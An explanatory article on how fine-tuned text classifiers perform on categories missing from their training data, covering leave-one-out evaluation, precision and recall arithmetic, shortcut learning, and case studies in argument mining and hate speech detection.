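# How fine-tuned text classifiers perform on categories missing from their training data

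## What an unseen category is and how performance on it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to pieces of writing. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use them to find hate speech and fraud, and companies may use them in chatbots to identify what a customer wants. Most classifiers in recent research began as language models, which are neural networks that learned the patterns of language from very large amounts of unlabelled text. This first stage is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples that people have labelled.

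An unseen category is a kind of text, such as one target group, topic or scam type, with no labelled examples in the fine-tuning data. Labelled examples never cover everything a classifier will meet. Annotators may have collected abuse aimed at some groups but not others, and fraudsters keep inventing schemes after data collection ends. A category still counts as unseen if it appeared only in the pretraining data. For example, a model fine-tuned without any romance scams was very probably pretrained on text about them.

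### From language model to classifier

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is still the textbook case, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how it works as a classifier. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker token in front of them. The network turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, in each of which every token draws information from all the others. By the last layer the marker's list of numbers, h, serves as a summary of the whole text. A small extra layer, the classification head, converts h into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

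p(class | text) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W and b are the head's weights. Their initial values carry no information about the labels. During fine-tuning, the software runs a labelled example through the network, computes the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually several times.

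Newer language models read from left to right, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares two ways of turning such models into classifiers: putting a head on the last token, or keeping the model as a text generator and training it to write the label in answer to a prompt. Both methods freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, which takes far fewer computing resources. On patents in five classes, a model with 3 billion parameters and a head had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, both defined below) of 0.860 with 12 million trainable weights, compared with 0.854 for a BERT model for patents with 346 million.

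During training, a classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the labelled examples. With a classification head, the class names do not enter the calculation, so a developer could rename "hateful" to "class 2" and get the same classifier. Any ability it has to recognise hatefulness comes from the examples and from pretraining, so its behaviour on a kind of hatefulness absent from the examples is an open question.

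### Three ways for a category to be missing

A yes/no classifier for hate speech might be trained on attacks on women and on Muslims but none on disabled people. Attacks on disabled people are then a missing subtype of the positive class. The classifier can still label such an attack correctly, since "yes" is one of its two possible answers, and it may well do so.

A classifier with many classes can receive a text that fits none of them. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to recognise requests such as "book flight" and "check weather" and then receives "play music". The classifier has no label for that request and must choose an old one, so it will be wrong every time, however well it represents the text internally. The usual remedy is to let it abstain, for instance when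 its highest probability falls below a cut-off. Costache and colleagues point out that the cut-off is hard to set because nobody knows beforehand what share of the incoming texts will belong to new classes. Researchers also have to score old and new classes separately. In *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for discovering new classes in several languages, a baseline that never updates typically exceeds 90% accuracy on the classes it was trained on, and an average over all texts could hide a complete failure on the rest.

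In the remaining situation, the classifier receives the category in words at the moment of use. Costache and colleagues describe a well-known version, proposed by Yin and colleagues in 2019, that uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. To find out whether a text is about politics, the user uses the model to check whether the text implies the sentence "The previous text is about politics". The user repeats this for every other candidate category and takes the one with the highest confidence. Here the meaning of the label does affect the result, but somebody must already know that the category exists and be able to name it.

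These situations need different measurements. When a subtype is missing, the natural measure is the share of the new texts that the classifier flags. When the label itself is missing, the classifier can never assign the correct one, so it is more useful to measure how often it abstains. A score from one situation is therefore poor evidence about performance in another.

### Leaving one category out, and the control

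Researchers cannot test a classifier on categories that do not exist yet, so they withhold existing categories to simulate new ones. In a leave-one-category-out test, they remove every example of one category from the training data, fine-tune a fresh model on the rest, and score it on the removed category. They repeat this for every category, restoring the previous one each time. They must also remove the category from the validation data, the separate examples developers use to decide when to stop training. Otherwise, information about it influences the choice of model.

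The resulting score means little unless it is compared with the score on the same category when it was in training. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hate speech in the categories it trained on and 60% in the one left out. Perhaps the left-out category consists of veiled insults, and a classifier with plenty of veiled insults in its training data would still catch only 65%. Then only 5 points of the 30-point gap come from the category being unseen, and the other 25 come from it being hard.

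Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make the argument with a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. Had it trained on B, it would have scored 80 on B; had it trained on C, only 70 on C. The visible drop is 15 points in both cases, yet the model loses 5 points on B for lack of B's examples and on C it loses nothing. They call the visible drop the source drop and the loss against the control the target drop. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

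source drop = target drop + (score within the source − score within the target)

The bracket measures how much harder the target is, independent of transfer. Across more than 14,000 combinations of model, training domain and test domain, covering seven language tasks, this difference in difficulty explained at least three quarters of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drop in five of the tasks. Some of this is built into the formula, since the difference is one of the source drop's two components, but it still means that a naive comparison in those tasks mostly measures difficulty. The control can also reveal losses that the naive comparison misses, because a model can move to an easier domain and still do much worse there than expected. In sentiment analysis, one large model's worst source drop was 14 points, while its worst target drop was 20.

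*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, rests on the same reasoning. Most projects have too few labelled examples to train on the target data alone, so the practical alternative is to train on a mixture of old and new data, keeping the total about the same size, and score on the new data only. In a leave-one-category-out test, that mixture is the full training set, though a careful experimenter will also make up the number of examples lost when a category is removed. Difficulty alone can greatly reduce accuracy. On a *WILDS* dataset of online comments, a classifier averaged 92% accuracy but managed only 56% on its worst subgroup, even though every subgroup was present in training.

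A small experiment by Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, has the control and a further baseline. They collected 1,177 short phrases, had two annotators rate each for the intensity of eight emotions, and fine-tuned two models from the company Mistral, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. Then they left out one emotion at a time. The models gave ratings from 0 to 100 instead of yes/no answers, and the prompt named the emotion, so this is a case of a category given in words. The score is a correlation that also penalises ratings on the wrong scale, with 100 as perfect agreement. Averaged over the eight emotions, the results come to:

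| Model | No fine-tuning | Emotion left out | Emotion in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 36.5 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 65.9 | 75.6 | 79.4 |

The two models perform almost equally when trained on every emotion. Leaving an emotion out lowers the larger model's score by 4 points and the smaller model's by 25. The left-hand column shows that even the smaller model gained from practice on the other emotions. Part of its shortfall came from mistakes in carrying out the task, as it sometimes rated the wrong emotion or skipped the one in question. The control also helps interpret scores on single emotions. The larger model scored 54 on surprise when surprise was left out of training, but only 62 with full training, so the 54 is weak evidence of a failure to generalise.

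### New categories and new datasets

Many categories come in their own separate datasets, each with its own source, typical text length, time period and annotators. Leaving out such a category also removes texts with those characteristics from the training data, and a drop in the score could come from any of these differences. Testing on an unseen category is therefore different from testing on an unseen dataset, even when both tests use the same files. Researchers who study malicious prompts often test on unseen datasets deliberately, which they call a leave-one-dataset-out test.

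*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) comes close to isolating the effect of new categories. Its classifier sorts texts on the life sciences into four styles, including scientific and disinformative. The test used three topics absent from training (climate change, pandemics and urine) but took the texts from familiar sources. Performance was about the same as on an ordinary test set. Scores on the new topics were higher for two styles and lower for the other two, with no gap larger than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging for new topics, but it doesn't show how the classifier would perform on new websites, because a classifier that had learned to recognise the familiar websites would also have passed this test.

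The choice of what to hold out can also distort the score on seen categories, which serves as the control. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied classifiers that assign product codes to lines in purchase records. Because organisations buy the same things repeatedly, about 60% of the test lines in a random split also appeared in the training data. On Californian purchase orders, the best of the simple classifiers got 56% of the repeated lines right and 32% of the new ones. A "seen" score from a random split would therefore partly reflect memorised lines, and comparing against it would overstate how much accuracy is lost by leaving a category out.

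Whether a category counts as unseen also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful text, used one list of harms for training and an independently designed one for testing. No narrow category in one list matches a single category in the other. Yet 10 of the 12 broad test categories have a loose counterpart in training, and "Indiscriminate Weapons" in one list covers much the same ground as "WMDs" in the other. Using separate lists guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training labels, but it gives weaker evidence about unseen categories, because a category with a new name can contain a familiar kind of text.

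### Recall, precision and AUC

Recall is the share of positive texts in the test data that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text, often 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

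Precision follows from the other quantities. Write π for the share of positives in the test data, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N texts the classifier correctly flags πrN and wrongly flags (1 − π)fN. Therefore

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses this relation to predict how precision changes when positives become rarer. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used the same detector to look for economic announcements in market prices on three sets of candidate dates. Its precision was 1.00 when every candidate was a real announcement, 0.91 when 82% were, and 0.18 when about 10% were. Comparing two categories on precision or F1 therefore requires an adjustment if their test sets have different shares of positives.

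Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by πr gives a more useful form, which also appears in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025):

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (f/r))

At a fixed share of positives, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. Take 10,000 texts, 500 of them positive, so that π is 0.05:

| Recall | False positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | r/f | Precision |
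|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 450 | 190 | 45 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 225 | 190 | 22.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.45 | 0.005 | 225 | 47.5 | 90 | 0.83 |

If recall halves and the false positive rate stays the same, precision falls from 0.70 to 0.54. If the false positive rate also halves, precision stays at 0.70. If the false positive rate drops to a quarter of its original value, with recall still halved, precision rises to 0.83, even though the classifier misses more than half of what it should find.

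Which of these happens depends heavily on where the negatives come from. When a yes/no classifier flags a harmless post, the error doesn't belong to a particular category, such as abuse of women or abuse of Muslims. Many studies therefore test every category's positives against the same pool of harmless texts. A classifier at a fixed threshold then has one false positive rate for all categories. If positives also make up the same share of each test set, a category with lower recall must have lower precision, so the lower precision is not a separate finding. This relationship is slightly looser when comparing a model trained without the category to one trained with it, because retraining can also change the false positive rate. Other studies give each category its own negatives. For example, a debate topic comes with its own sentences that contain no argument. If few of them resemble anything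 the classifier has learned to flag, false alarms can fall faster than recall, which is how precision can rise on debate topics missing from training.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 whatever the share of positives, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* lists as an advantage of the measure. Because AUC measures how well the classifier ranks texts, it can be high even when the classifier flags almost nothing at the threshold in use.

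### Surface cues, shortcuts and other explanations

A surface cue is a word, format, length or style that goes with a label without being what the label means. For example, messages in capital letters are more often scams, but the capitals are not what makes them scams. Relying on such cues is called "shortcut learning", a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differs systematically. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on a beach. In a dataset of arguments, BERT picked the right line of reasoning more often than chance by checking for the word "not".

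Another of their examples is closer to the problem of unseen categories. A network that detected pneumonia on X-rays did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and to use that to predict pneumonia, which was more common at some hospitals than others. The token is a category-specific shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label only within certain training categories or datasets. In text, the equivalent might be the name of a minority that occurs mostly in hateful posts in the training data. A classifier that relies on the name will miss hatred against anyone else and will also flag harmless posts that contain it.

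Some surface cues are shared by known and unseen categories. If all known scams press the victim to act quickly, and the next scam does too, a classifier that only detects urgency will catch it. A classifier can therefore have good recall on an unseen category while relying on a superficial rule. Poor recall doesn't prove that the classifier took a shortcut either, because at least three other things can cause it even when the control score is high.

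A classifier can miss an unseen category because the decision threshold is too high for it. Suppose harmless posts score around 0.05, familiar hate speech around 0.95, and hate speech against a new group around 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 gives zero recall on the new group, but a threshold of 0.3 would catch all of it. AUC is close to 1 because hateful posts almost always score higher than harmless ones. What the classifier learned carries over to the new group, but produces lower scores. Comparing recall with AUC reveals such cases.

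Differing label definitions are harder to spot. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, tested how well fine-tuned models and general-purpose chat models given no labelled examples sorted violent attacks by type. On bombings, the best chat model scored an F1 of 0.95, level with the fine-tuned models. On the type "Unknown", the chat models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. The human coders used "Unknown" for attacks they didn't assign to any other type, and a model can learn where they drew that line only from their decisions. Similarly, "hate speech" can mean different things in two datasets if their annotators worked from different instructions.

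Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate some of these causes by splitting a loss in performance into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of hard but familiar examples, the second from a changed relation between input and label, and the third from examples that were rare or absent in training. A change of definition belongs to the second part. However, their method can compare the relation between input and label only on inputs that both datasets share, and a new category may share few. The third part also doesn't distinguish errors caused by shortcuts from errors that occur simply because the model hasn't learned about such examples.

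The remaining explanation for a low score on an unseen category is that the pretrained model may lack the knowledge the category requires. A model that has never seen a particular slur cannot recognise it as one, whatever rule it learned from other slurs. Scores from before fine-tuning give some indication of whether knowledge is missing. In the experiment by Fabozzi and colleagues, the smaller model scored 11 on disgust before fine-tuning and the larger scored 59. After fine-tuning without disgust, they scored 46 and 65, and with disgust included they scored 67 and 64. The labelled disgust examples seem to have given the smaller model knowledge that pretraining had not, so a shortcut is not needed to explain why it did badly without them.

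## Detecting arguments on a debate topic missing from training

Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments in text. One application is a search engine that takes a controversial topic, such as nuclear energy, and returns sentences that argue for or against it. Users can enter any topic, so the search engine will often have to classify sentences on topics with no labelled examples.

*Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (Stab, Miller and Gurevych, 2018) introduced a dataset for studying this problem. The researchers picked eight topics at random from online lists of controversies, including abortion, cloning, gun control and the minimum wage, and collected the top 50 web pages that Google returned for each. Crowd workers then judged every sentence. A sentence counted as an argument if it gave evidence or reasoning for or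 against the topic, so a demand to abolish federal wage standards, with no reason given, did not count. After dropping sentences whose label remained too uncertain, the researchers had 25,492, of which 43.7% were arguments. Because all eight topics share the same collection method and definition of an argument, a classifier tested on a topic left out of training faces a change of topic and little else.

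### Higher precision, much lower recall

In the leave-one-category-out test, Stab and colleagues trained on seven topics and tested on the eighth. As a control, they trained on the eighth topic and tested on the same test sentences. The control had about a seventh as much training data, so any advantage it had comes from training on the test topic.

Their basic model was a BiLSTM, a type of neural network older than BERT that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Only its word vectors were pretrained. The best of their topic-aware models also took the topic's name as input and used it to give relevant words more weight. In the table, precision and recall are the published averages over the eight topics, and the last two columns are estimated from those averages.

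| Model | Test topic | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | in training | 0.666 | 0.809 | 0.315 | 1.36 |
| BiLSTM | left out | 0.728 | 0.376 | 0.109 | 0.92 |
| Topic-aware | in training | 0.682 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 1.38 |
| Topic-aware | left out | 0.749 | 0.516 | 0.134 | 1.15 |

On an unseen topic, the BiLSTM missed more than 60% of arguments, but a larger share of the sentences it flagged were arguments. A much simpler classifier based only on which words occur changed in the same way, with recall falling from 0.728 to 0.401 and precision rising slightly.

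Stab and colleagues took the higher precision as a sign that the networks had learned properties that arguments share across topics. The false positive rates suggest a less flattering explanation. They follow from the precision formula, solved for f:

f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

With π at 0.437, the BiLSTM's false-positive rate is 0.809 × 0.776 × 0.334/0.666 = 0.315 on a familiar topic and 0.376 × 0.776 × 0.272/0.728 = 0.109 on an unseen one. These are approximations, because the formula doesn't hold exactly for averages over eight topics. Starting from the published accuracy instead of precision gives 0.34 and 0.13. For the topic-aware model, the estimates imply that it flagged about 2,590 test sentences with the topic in training and 1,535 without, close to the actual counts of 2,662 and 1,515.

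Recall fell to a little under half its former value and the false positive rate to about a third, which is why precision rose. The classifier had become stricter. To see whether it had also become worse at telling arguments from other sentences, suppose that the scores of both classes follow normal distributions of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

separation = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

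where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the BiLSTM this gives 0.874 + 0.482 = 1.36 on familiar topics and −0.316 + 1.232 = 0.92 on unseen ones, equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 0.83 to 0.74.

Under the same assumption, if the BiLSTM had kept its original false positive rate on unseen topics, its recall would have been about 0.67 and its precision about 0.62, down from 0.666. So roughly 14 of the 43 points of lost recall come from weaker separation and 29 from strictness. (Taking the two changes in the opposite order gives 17 and 26.) A lower threshold could have recovered much of the recall, but would have given up the gain in precision.

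The effect of leaving a topic out of training also varied widely between topics. On the minimum wage, the BiLSTM's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for arguments and non-arguments) fell from 0.792 to 0.435. On cloning it rose from 0.685 to 0.711, and it also rose on the death penalty. For those two topics, training on more labelled sentences about other topics worked better than training on fewer sentences about the topic itself.

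Stab and colleagues examined samples of the topic-aware model's errors on unseen topics. Of 100 false alarms, 42 were off-topic, and the other 58 were mostly background information or opinions without reasons. Of the sampled arguments the model missed, 61 didn't mention the topic explicitly but argued about something connected to it. For example, the model didn't link cloning to shorter waiting lists for donated organs, or nuclear energy to working conditions in uranium mines. A person who knew nothing about these debates might miss the connection too, so these errors look more like missing knowledge than a shortcut.

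Labelled examples supplied some of that knowledge. When Stab and colleagues added 30% of the missing topic's data to the training set, roughly 700 sentences, the topic-aware model's recall rose to 0.802, slightly above the control's. Precision fell as they added examples, which again suggests the model had labelled sentences as arguments less readily on unfamiliar topics. The plain BiLSTM's recall stayed below the control's even with all of the topic's training data.

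### Topic words as cues

Pretrained language models' scores fall less on these topics. Fromm, Faerman and Seidl (2019), in *TACAM*, tested BERT on the same dataset. Its macro F1 was 0.79 when the topic was in the training data and 0.72 when it was not, a drop about half as large as the BiLSTM's. When the input included the topic's name, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80.

BERT could do nearly as well on a missing topic without having learned what an argument is, because the eight topics might share misleading cues. To investigate this, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, fine-tuned BERT to sort the sentences into arguments for, arguments against and non-arguments. Its macro F1 on left-out topics averaged 0.642, against 0.665 for a model trained on all eight. They then used LIME, which removes words from a sentence at random and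 weights each word by its effect on the classifier's output.

For each left-out topic, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues listed the 20 words with the largest total weight and sorted them by hand. The gun control list included "guns", "criminals", "background" and "checks", but no words typical of arguments in general, such as "if" or "would". The researchers reported that 62.5% of the listed words were topic words. In the lists they published, the share is only about a third, since many of the other words are common ones like "the" or opinionated ones like "murder". Topic words still outnumber argument words by nearly three to one. Ranking by total weight favours frequent words, but argument words almost disappeared from the lists when the researchers corrected for frequency.

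Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues call these topic words spurious because nobody would expect the word "guns" to decide whether a sentence is an argument. The classifier had not trained on any sentences from the gun control pages, so it can't have learned the cue there. The researchers think some cues carry over between closely related topics. For example, crime comes up in debates about both guns and the death penalty. If they are right, the standard test is too easy, and classifiers should do worse on topics less related to the ones they trained on.

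To test this, they trained a second BERT model with almost all topic words hidden. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a blank token, except for 67 words that occur in all eight topics, such as "people", "cause" and "policy". Then they tried both models on two other datasets, one of Wikipedia sentences on 50 topics and one of online debates about vaccination.

| Test data | BERT, all words | BERT, topic words hidden |
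|---|---|---|
| Left-out topic, same dataset (three classes) | 0.642 | 0.501 |
| Wikipedia sentences (two classes) | 0.656 | 0.670 |
| Vaccination debates (two classes) | 0.504 | 0.569 |

Hiding most of the vocabulary lowered the score by 14 points on the original dataset but raised it on the other two. This is fairly good evidence that the ordinary model relied on cues that work only among the original topics. But the gain on the Wikipedia sentences is small, and both models did far worse on the two new datasets than a model also trained on them, which scored 0.813 and 0.856. The vaccination dataset also labels opinionated claims as arguments, while Stab and colleagues would often have counted them as non-arguments, so some of the failure there could come from a change in what the label means.

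### Seventeen datasets

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, extended the test to 17 datasets. They chose these from 52 because they were reproducible, large enough and suited to labelling single sentences as argument or non-argument. The texts range from medical abstracts and student essays to presidential debates and tweets. They drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each dataset and used 60% of these for training. They fine-tuned BERT, its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, a model with extra pretraining designed to capture the structure of arguments in tweets.

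In the first experiment, each model was trained on one dataset and tested on all 17. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the best model's macro F1 averaged 0.79. Of the transfers to a different dataset, 97% scored below that average, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5, about what guessing achieves on balanced data. The exceptions were mostly between similar texts. For example, BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific papers about sustainable development.

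The second experiment was a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trained each model on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth. On average, the best of the four models scored 0.12 below the control and the worst scored 0.18 below. These figures may understate the loss, because Feger and colleagues chose the training settings using development data from the target dataset. The table gives the best score of any model on each of six datasets. Its middle column shows results from a third experiment, described below.

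| Dataset | Trained on it | Trained on it, function words removed | Trained on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINARG (company earnings calls) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| IAM (mixed online texts) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| UKP (the eight topics of Stab and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ARGUMINSCI (computer graphics papers) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| AFS (online debates) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| AEC (online debates) | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

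The losses vary widely between datasets. On earnings calls, a model with no labelled examples from the dataset did almost as well as one trained on it, though neither did very well. On AEC, the difference was 39 points.

### Removing the function words

Feger and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising subject matter. Sentences across the 17 datasets are similar in length, grammar and readability, but their content words mostly differ from one dataset to the next, and also differ between arguments and non-arguments. A model could therefore use subject matter as a shortcut for telling the two categories apart.

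The researchers tested the idea by deleting function words ("the", "against"), discourse markers ("because", "therefore") and punctuation, which removed about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". They reasoned that the deleted words hold an argument together, so a model that recognises arguments by their structure should do much worse without them.

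Stripping the sentences hardly changed most models' scores. In transfers between single datasets, the average scores of BERT and DistilBERT fell by at most 0.02, and RoBERTa's stayed the same. WRAP's fell by 0.05, the only statistically significant drop. Within datasets, the best score on stripped sentences was on average within 0.07 of the best score on complete ones.

The within-dataset result is more informative than the transfer result. On the eight topics of Stab and colleagues, a model can score 0.78 without seeing the word "because", so a high score on that dataset is no evidence that a classifier follows the reasoning. The transfer result is harder to interpret because BERT averaged only 0.58 before the deletions. Guessing scores about 0.5, so a drop of 0.02 would be a quarter of BERT's margin over guessing.

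Some of the remaining words are also not topic words. "Increase" and "easily" can describe the benefits of a policy, and a human reader could often guess from them that the original sentence gave a reason. A classifier that relies on such words may be using part of an argument's meaning. The experiment therefore shows that the models can work without function words, but not that they depend on shortcuts. It's also unclear from the paper's description whether the models were trained on stripped sentences or only tested on them. If they were trained on them, they may use "because" when it is available and rely on content words when it isn't.

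AEC happens to provide a check on the method, because its arguments are sentences containing one of a few markers, such as "so", "if" and "but". Models trained on it reached 0.96, but without function words the best of them scored 0.59. So the deletions remove the markers, and these models use the markers to predict the label. This didn't help them on other datasets, where models trained on AEC never scored above 0.63. Words like "if" are supposed to signal arguments in general, but here they became a category-specific shortcut, much as "not" did for BERT in the earlier test of choosing between lines of reasoning.

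### More varied training data and extra pretraining

Training on 16 datasets instead of one raised average macro F1 on the target from 0.56–0.61, depending on the model, to 0.63–0.66. Removing function words now lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by 0.03 each, a statistically significant drop. Feger and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the models less dependent on shortcuts. That is plausible, since a subject-matter cue from one dataset is of little use on the other 15. But the joint models also had 16 times as many training sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. When Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT on up to three further argument datasets alongside the original one, its score on left-out topics rose only from 0.642 to 0.644.

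WRAP had the highest average in both experiments, and Feger and colleagues credit its special pretraining. Much of its lead in the leave-one-dataset-out test comes from one dataset, a collection of tweets called TACO, on which it scored 0.76 and the other models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Without TACO, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa shrinks to less than 0.01. TACO was probably not as new to WRAP as it was to the other models. *The Limits of Progress* (Feger, 2025), a dissertation that covers both the dataset and the model, presents the pretraining as a way of building TACO's definitions into the model's representations.

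### Different definitions of an argument

Eleven of the 17 datasets define an argument by the presence of a claim, which some define as a conclusion and others as a stance on the topic. The remaining datasets require evidence, an inference, or particular words.

Feger and colleagues cite the models' errors as evidence that the disagreement over definitions lowers scores. On average, the models correctly flagged 28% of test sentences as arguments, missed another 22% that were arguments, and wrongly flagged 13%. Since half the sentences were arguments, recall was 0.56 and the false positive rate was 0.26. The researchers attribute the larger share of missed arguments to conflicting definitions, but it could equally come from the strictness that the BiLSTM showed on unseen topics, where the definition stayed the same.

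Touché's competition *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) produced much better evidence. It gave teams ten of the 17 datasets for training, then tested their systems on 340 tweets from TACO. Each tweet had three labels: one by TACO's own rules, one by those of a dataset of student essays, and one by those of a dataset of US presidential debates. The training data included the essays and debates but not TACO. Since the tweets are identical in all three versions, any difference between the scores comes from the labels.

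| System | Ten known datasets | Tweets, TACO rules | Tweets, essay rules | Tweets, debate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The fine-tuned Mistral model scored 11 to 14 points higher on the tweets when the labels followed rules used in its training data, and RoBERTa scored 7 points higher. So differing definitions explain a substantial part of the loss on a new dataset, even though both systems received information about the annotation guidelines. They don't explain all of it, because Mistral's scores with those labels, 0.62 and 0.65, are still well below the 0.79 and 0.76 it achieved on the essays and debates.

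The GPT-5.2 system scored higher on the tweets than on the ten known datasets, so the tweets were not especially difficult either. Touché's (2026) conference programme describes the system's method as in-context learning, in which a model works from instructions and examples in its prompt without further training. The system came first on the new tweets and second to last on the known datasets, while the fine-tuned Mistral model came first on the known datasets and last on the tweets.

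## Detecting hate speech against groups missing from training

Hate speech attacks people because they belong to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. The targeted group in a hateful post is much like the topic of an argument, and a classifier trained on attacks against some groups will eventually have to classify attacks against others.

### How a group's name becomes a cue

A classifier can use the name of a frequently attacked group as a category-specific shortcut for detecting hate speech. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead the classifier to block harmless posts because they mention a certain group and to leave up real attacks on another.

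A simplified calculation shows how one cue produces both. Suppose 30% of the training posts are hateful, and the word "Muslims" appears in 20% of the hateful posts but only 2% of the harmless ones. A classifier that treats each word as separate evidence will multiply the odds of hate by 10 when it sees the word. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so a neutral post about Muslims gets odds of 4.3, a probability of 81%, and the classifier flags it.

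Suppose the other words in a post are mildly hostile and double the odds of hate. If the post is about Muslims, the probability of hate is 90%. If it is about a group that the training posts never mention, the group's name has no effect, and the absence of the word "Muslims" slightly lowers the probability. The result is 41%, so the classifier misses the post at a threshold of 0.5.

Pretrained models represent the names of related groups similarly, so a classifier that learns to associate "Muslims" with hate speech may also associate "Sikhs" with it. This would raise recall on hate speech against Sikhs, but the classifier would be flagging posts for the name rather than the hateful content, so it would also flag more harmless posts about Sikhs.

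### Training on one group at a time

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested how well classifiers trained on hate speech against one group detect it against another. They used four datasets of news comments and social media posts whose annotators had recorded the targeted group, and built a separate corpus for each of ten groups: women, Black people, Muslims and Arabs (combined), LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, white people, men and Christians. They drew each corpus's hateful posts in equal numbers from the four datasets and made every corpus 30% hateful and 70% harmless. If a classifier does worse on a group it wasn't trained on, this design largely rules out differences in source or in the share of hateful posts as the cause.

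The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each of the ten corpora and tested it on all ten, averaging over five runs. F1 on the hateful class often fell from over 0.70 when the training and test groups matched to below 0.40 when they didn't.

Yoder and colleagues give no separate recall or precision, but the fixed ratio narrows down the possibilities. With 30% positives, flagging every post would already give an F1 of 0.46, so a classifier below 0.40 must be missing a lot of hate speech. In terms of recall r and the false positive rate f,

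F1 = 0.6r / (0.3r + 0.7f + 0.3)

If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in both cases, a fall in F1 from 0.70 to 0.40 means recall drops from 0.66 to 0.31.

Transfer worked best between groups of the same kind. When the researchers compressed the table of scores into two dimensions, the groups formed three clusters: religion, race and ethnicity, and gender and sexuality. They pooled the posts by these categories and repeated the test. F1 scores sometimes fell by almost half when a classifier was tested on a category other than the one it was trained on. Classifiers trained on racial or religious hate did particularly badly on hate about gender or sexuality, but less badly when transferring between race and religion. The researchers suggest that hateful posts blur race and religion, for example by conflating Muslims with Arabs.

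Classifiers lost less performance when moving between socially dominant and marginalised groups than between demographic categories, although some theorists argue that hate against dominant groups, such as men or white people, is a different phenomenon. Removing hate against dominant groups from the training data significantly improved performance on two of seven datasets, but so did removing hate against other groups of similar frequency.

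To explain the poor transfer, Yoder and colleagues listed the words most typical of each corpus. Most were group names and slurs. Others came from stereotypes, history or current politics, such as "terrorist" for Muslims and Arabs, "oven" for Jews and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier that relies on a group's name is using a shortcut, whereas one that doesn't recognise "oven" as a reference to the Holocaust lacks knowledge that it would not have learned from attacks on women.

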